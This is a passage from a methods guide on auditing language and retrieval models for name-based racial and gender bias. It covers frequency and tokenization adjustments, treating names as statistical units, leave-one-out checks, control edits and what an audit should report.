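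Nayeem and Rafiei suggest a simpler adjustment, using one set of names to estimate the effect of splitting and subtracting it from the results for another set. On their test pairs, this reduced the average fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004 and the lending gap from 0.051 to 0.014. The effect varied so much between models and tasks that an auditor would have to estimate it again for each combination. The subtraction also removes the effects of anything else that differs between single-token and split names, including ambiguity.

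### Should an audit control for how common names are?

Suppose a model rates white men's names 0.40 points higher than Black women's, and a regression attributes 0.25 points of this gap to person counts. The bias could then be 0.40 or 0.15 points, depending on what the audit is meant to measure.

The argument against adjusting is that a name's rarity may be tied to the group. A Black woman's name may be rare in the training text because fewer people belong to her group or because writers mention its members less often. If the model disadvantages the group partly because its names are rare, subtracting 0.25 removes some of the harm the audit is meant to measure.

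The argument for adjusting is that a white man with an equally rare name would lose the same 0.25 points. That part of the gap is a reaction to unfamiliar names, so attributing the full 0.40 to race overstates the effect of race itself. Developers trying to fix the problem need to know this because training a model to ignore race may not change how it treats rare names.

There is a strong case for adjusting in van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets. The study tested whether an embedding score measures racial attitudes, and the frequency of Black names in an area's tweets is not an attitude. When the researchers controlled for the share of residents who are Black, the score was still significantly related to implicit and explicit bias. Only controlling for the frequency of Black names removed both relationships, although the two control variables are closely correlated.

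The same dispute arises over ambiguity and tokenization. An audit should therefore report both estimates and state which question each one answers:

| Estimate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted gap | How differently does the model treat people with these names, whatever the cause? |
| Adjusted gap | How differently does it treat names from different groups that are equally familiar, equally ambiguous and split into equally many tokens? |

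The unadjusted gap describes a whole group only if the names represent that group. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among white Americans, so an average over 20 distinctive names, each counted once, describes only people with those names. Choosing names in proportion to how common they are in the group would come closer to the group's overall experience.

The adjusted gap isn't purely an effect of race, because names also suggest age and social class. It can hide a difference between common and rare names. If the model has learned the racial association of common names but not of rare ones, the gap may be 0.3 among common names and zero among rare ones. The researcher can check this by letting the effect of group vary with person count, or by reporting the two gaps separately.

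### Counting names instead of prompts

An audit can produce thousands of answers from a few dozen names. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models decided whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Each model gave 5,400 answers for each business idea, but the founders had only 36 different names, six for each of six origins. Facchini therefore treats the name, not the answer, as the unit of inference.

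The difference can be large. If k is the number of names in a group and m is the number of answers per name, then:

standard error of the group average = √(variance between names / k + variance between answers / (k × m))

With Facchini's design, k is 6 and m is 150. If names differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.3, and answers about the same name vary with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.13. Treating all 900 answers as independent would give about 0.035, so the result would look almost four times as precise as it is. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same names would reduce the true standard error only to 0.12, but spreading the original 900 answers over 24 names would reduce it to 0.07.

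In another published audit, the p-value depended on how the tests were grouped. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* used a set of 43,065 tests, made from just 30 names, to examine whether scores change more when the two names in a test come from different racial groups. The p-value was below 0.001 when the analysis grouped the tests by profession, but 0.049 when it grouped them by pair of names. Even 0.049 is probably too low, because the 435 pairs are all the possible combinations of the 30 names, so each name appears in 29 pairs.

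The simplest safeguard is to average the answers for each name and compare the averages. A researcher can also use a random effect for each name, or repeatedly resample names from the list, keeping all of each name's answers together, to see how much the gap varies.

Using more names is better still. Keita and colleagues gave each combination of race and gender its own pool of names, so that the result wouldn't depend on just a few. Their résumés contain between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group, and no name appears on more than 12 résumés. Because these are full names, there may be far fewer different first names.

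### Does one name or one kind of name drive the result?

Leaving out one name at a time shows whether the gap depends on a single name. Suppose each group has ten names. Nine of group A's names average a rating of 5.1 and the tenth, Hunter, has 7.1, so the group averages 5.3. If group B averages 5.0, the gap is 0.3 with Hunter and 0.1 without it. The researcher should report the smallest and largest gaps found this way and look up the counts of any name that changes the result a lot.

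This check can miss a problem that several names share. To find one, the researcher can rerun the analysis without the ambiguous names, and once more without the rare ones. Removing any names can change the result, so the researcher needs a baseline for comparison. For example, 13 of the 50 white men's names in the list by An, Acquaye and colleagues are familiar words. A researcher could remove 13 of the other 37 names at random, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the gap changes at least as much as it does without the 13 words. If that seldom happens, the words probably affect the gap.

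The size of the gap before and after removing names is more informative than whether the gap loses significance. Removing names widens the confidence interval, which alone can turn a significant result into an insignificant one.

A gap that isn't statistically significant may be too uncertain to interpret. Before testing the models, Abdullah X decided that a difference smaller than 0.10 standard deviations would be too small to matter in practice. The gap was clearly within this limit for five of the eight models, and borderline or too imprecise to tell for the other three. The tests described treat applications, rather than the ten surnames in each group, as the units of analysis, so the conclusion is firmer for those surnames than for elite surnames in general.

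### Comparing name changes with other changes

A model's output sometimes changes in response to differences unrelated to race or gender. An audit needs to measure this background variation, starting by comparing the responses to the same prompt sent twice. Keita and colleagues included such a comparison. They also recalculated the salary gap they had found under 48 analysis choices, and it remained.

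A useful next step is to exchange names within a group. Seshadri and colleagues did this with four embedding models that rank résumés for a job. They changed the name on each of the five top-ranked résumés and checked whether the résumé stayed in the top five. When the new name changed the race or gender, the résumé dropped out 46 percent of the time on average. Exchanging two names from the same group had a very similar effect. Spacing changes and small typing errors also mattered, though generally less than names. With one model, mistral-embed, 73 percent of the résumés dropped out when spaces replaced the line breaks.

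These results suggest that much of the reshuffling is general instability, but they don't rule out bias. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed a résumé out of the top five 63 percent of the time, while the opposite change did so 28 percent of the time. Random instability would not favor one direction. An audit should therefore report which group gains, as well as how much the output changes.

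The retrieval audit compared names with a wider range of edits. Its main experiment combined 120 pairs made from 60 names with 33 professions and 14 profile templates, for a total of 55,440 swaps. The study stresses that these are not independent samples. The smaller experiment with invented strings, described earlier, also tested other kinds of edits, with five pairs of each. It measured how much each edit changes a profile's score:

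score sensitivity = |score A − score B| / average of the two scores

| Edit | Average score sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Replacing Emily with an invented string | 0.137 |
| Exchanging a white name for a Black name | 0.114 |
| Changing the institution, such as Harvard to Stanford | 0.047 |
| Changing an adjective, such as "dedicated" to "committed" | 0.034 |
| Changing a number, such as "ten" to "fifteen" | 0.015 |

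Name changes clearly have a larger effect than the ordinary edits. But given the result for invented strings, a large change in score isn't enough to show that the model is reacting to race.

The same study tested what predicts a name's effect on the score. It left out one name at a time and predicted that name's effect from the other 59, using either demographic labels or short sequences of letters. The measure below is 0 if the prediction is no better than the average of the other names and 1 if it is perfect. The figures are for query words such as "who" and "is":

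| Information used for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Race and gender | 0.109 |
| Letter sequences | 0.128 |
| Gender only | 0.143 |
| Letter sequences, race and gender | 0.186 |

Letters predicted the effect about as well as group labels did, so we can't tell from this audit whether the model is reacting to spelling or to race and gender. Spelling is related to both. Many women's names end in "a", for example. The study didn't control for frequency or second meanings in this test, so person count and person share would be natural additions.

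Control edits can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the same audit replaced "ten" wherever the letters occurred, which turned "extensive" into "exfifteensive". As a result, 80 of its 120 number tests compared a real word with a meaningless one. Replacing only whole words and reading a sample of the edited prompts prevent this.

It also helps to include a version with no name. In the study by Abdullah X, Qwen 3.7 Max scored the same applications 2.7 points lower with elite surnames than with no name, 3.3 points lower with common surnames, and 5.8 points lower with rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have shown a difference of about half a point and missed the larger effect of adding any name.

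### What to report

An audit that publishes the following lets readers judge how far ambiguous or rare names could have affected the result:

- the full list of names, with the source and cut-offs for their demographic associations
- each name's string count, person count and person share, with the corpus and the method used to find people
- each name's token count in every model tested
- the rules for matching or removing names, and how many names each group lost
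- the number of names per group and of answers per name, with confidence intervals that treat names as the units
- the unadjusted and adjusted gaps, with the question that each one answers
- the gap without ambiguous names, and the smallest and largest gap when one name is left out
- the change in output for repeated prompts, swaps within a group, invented names, edits that don't involve names and prompts with no name
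- the smallest gap that would matter in practice, chosen before the audit
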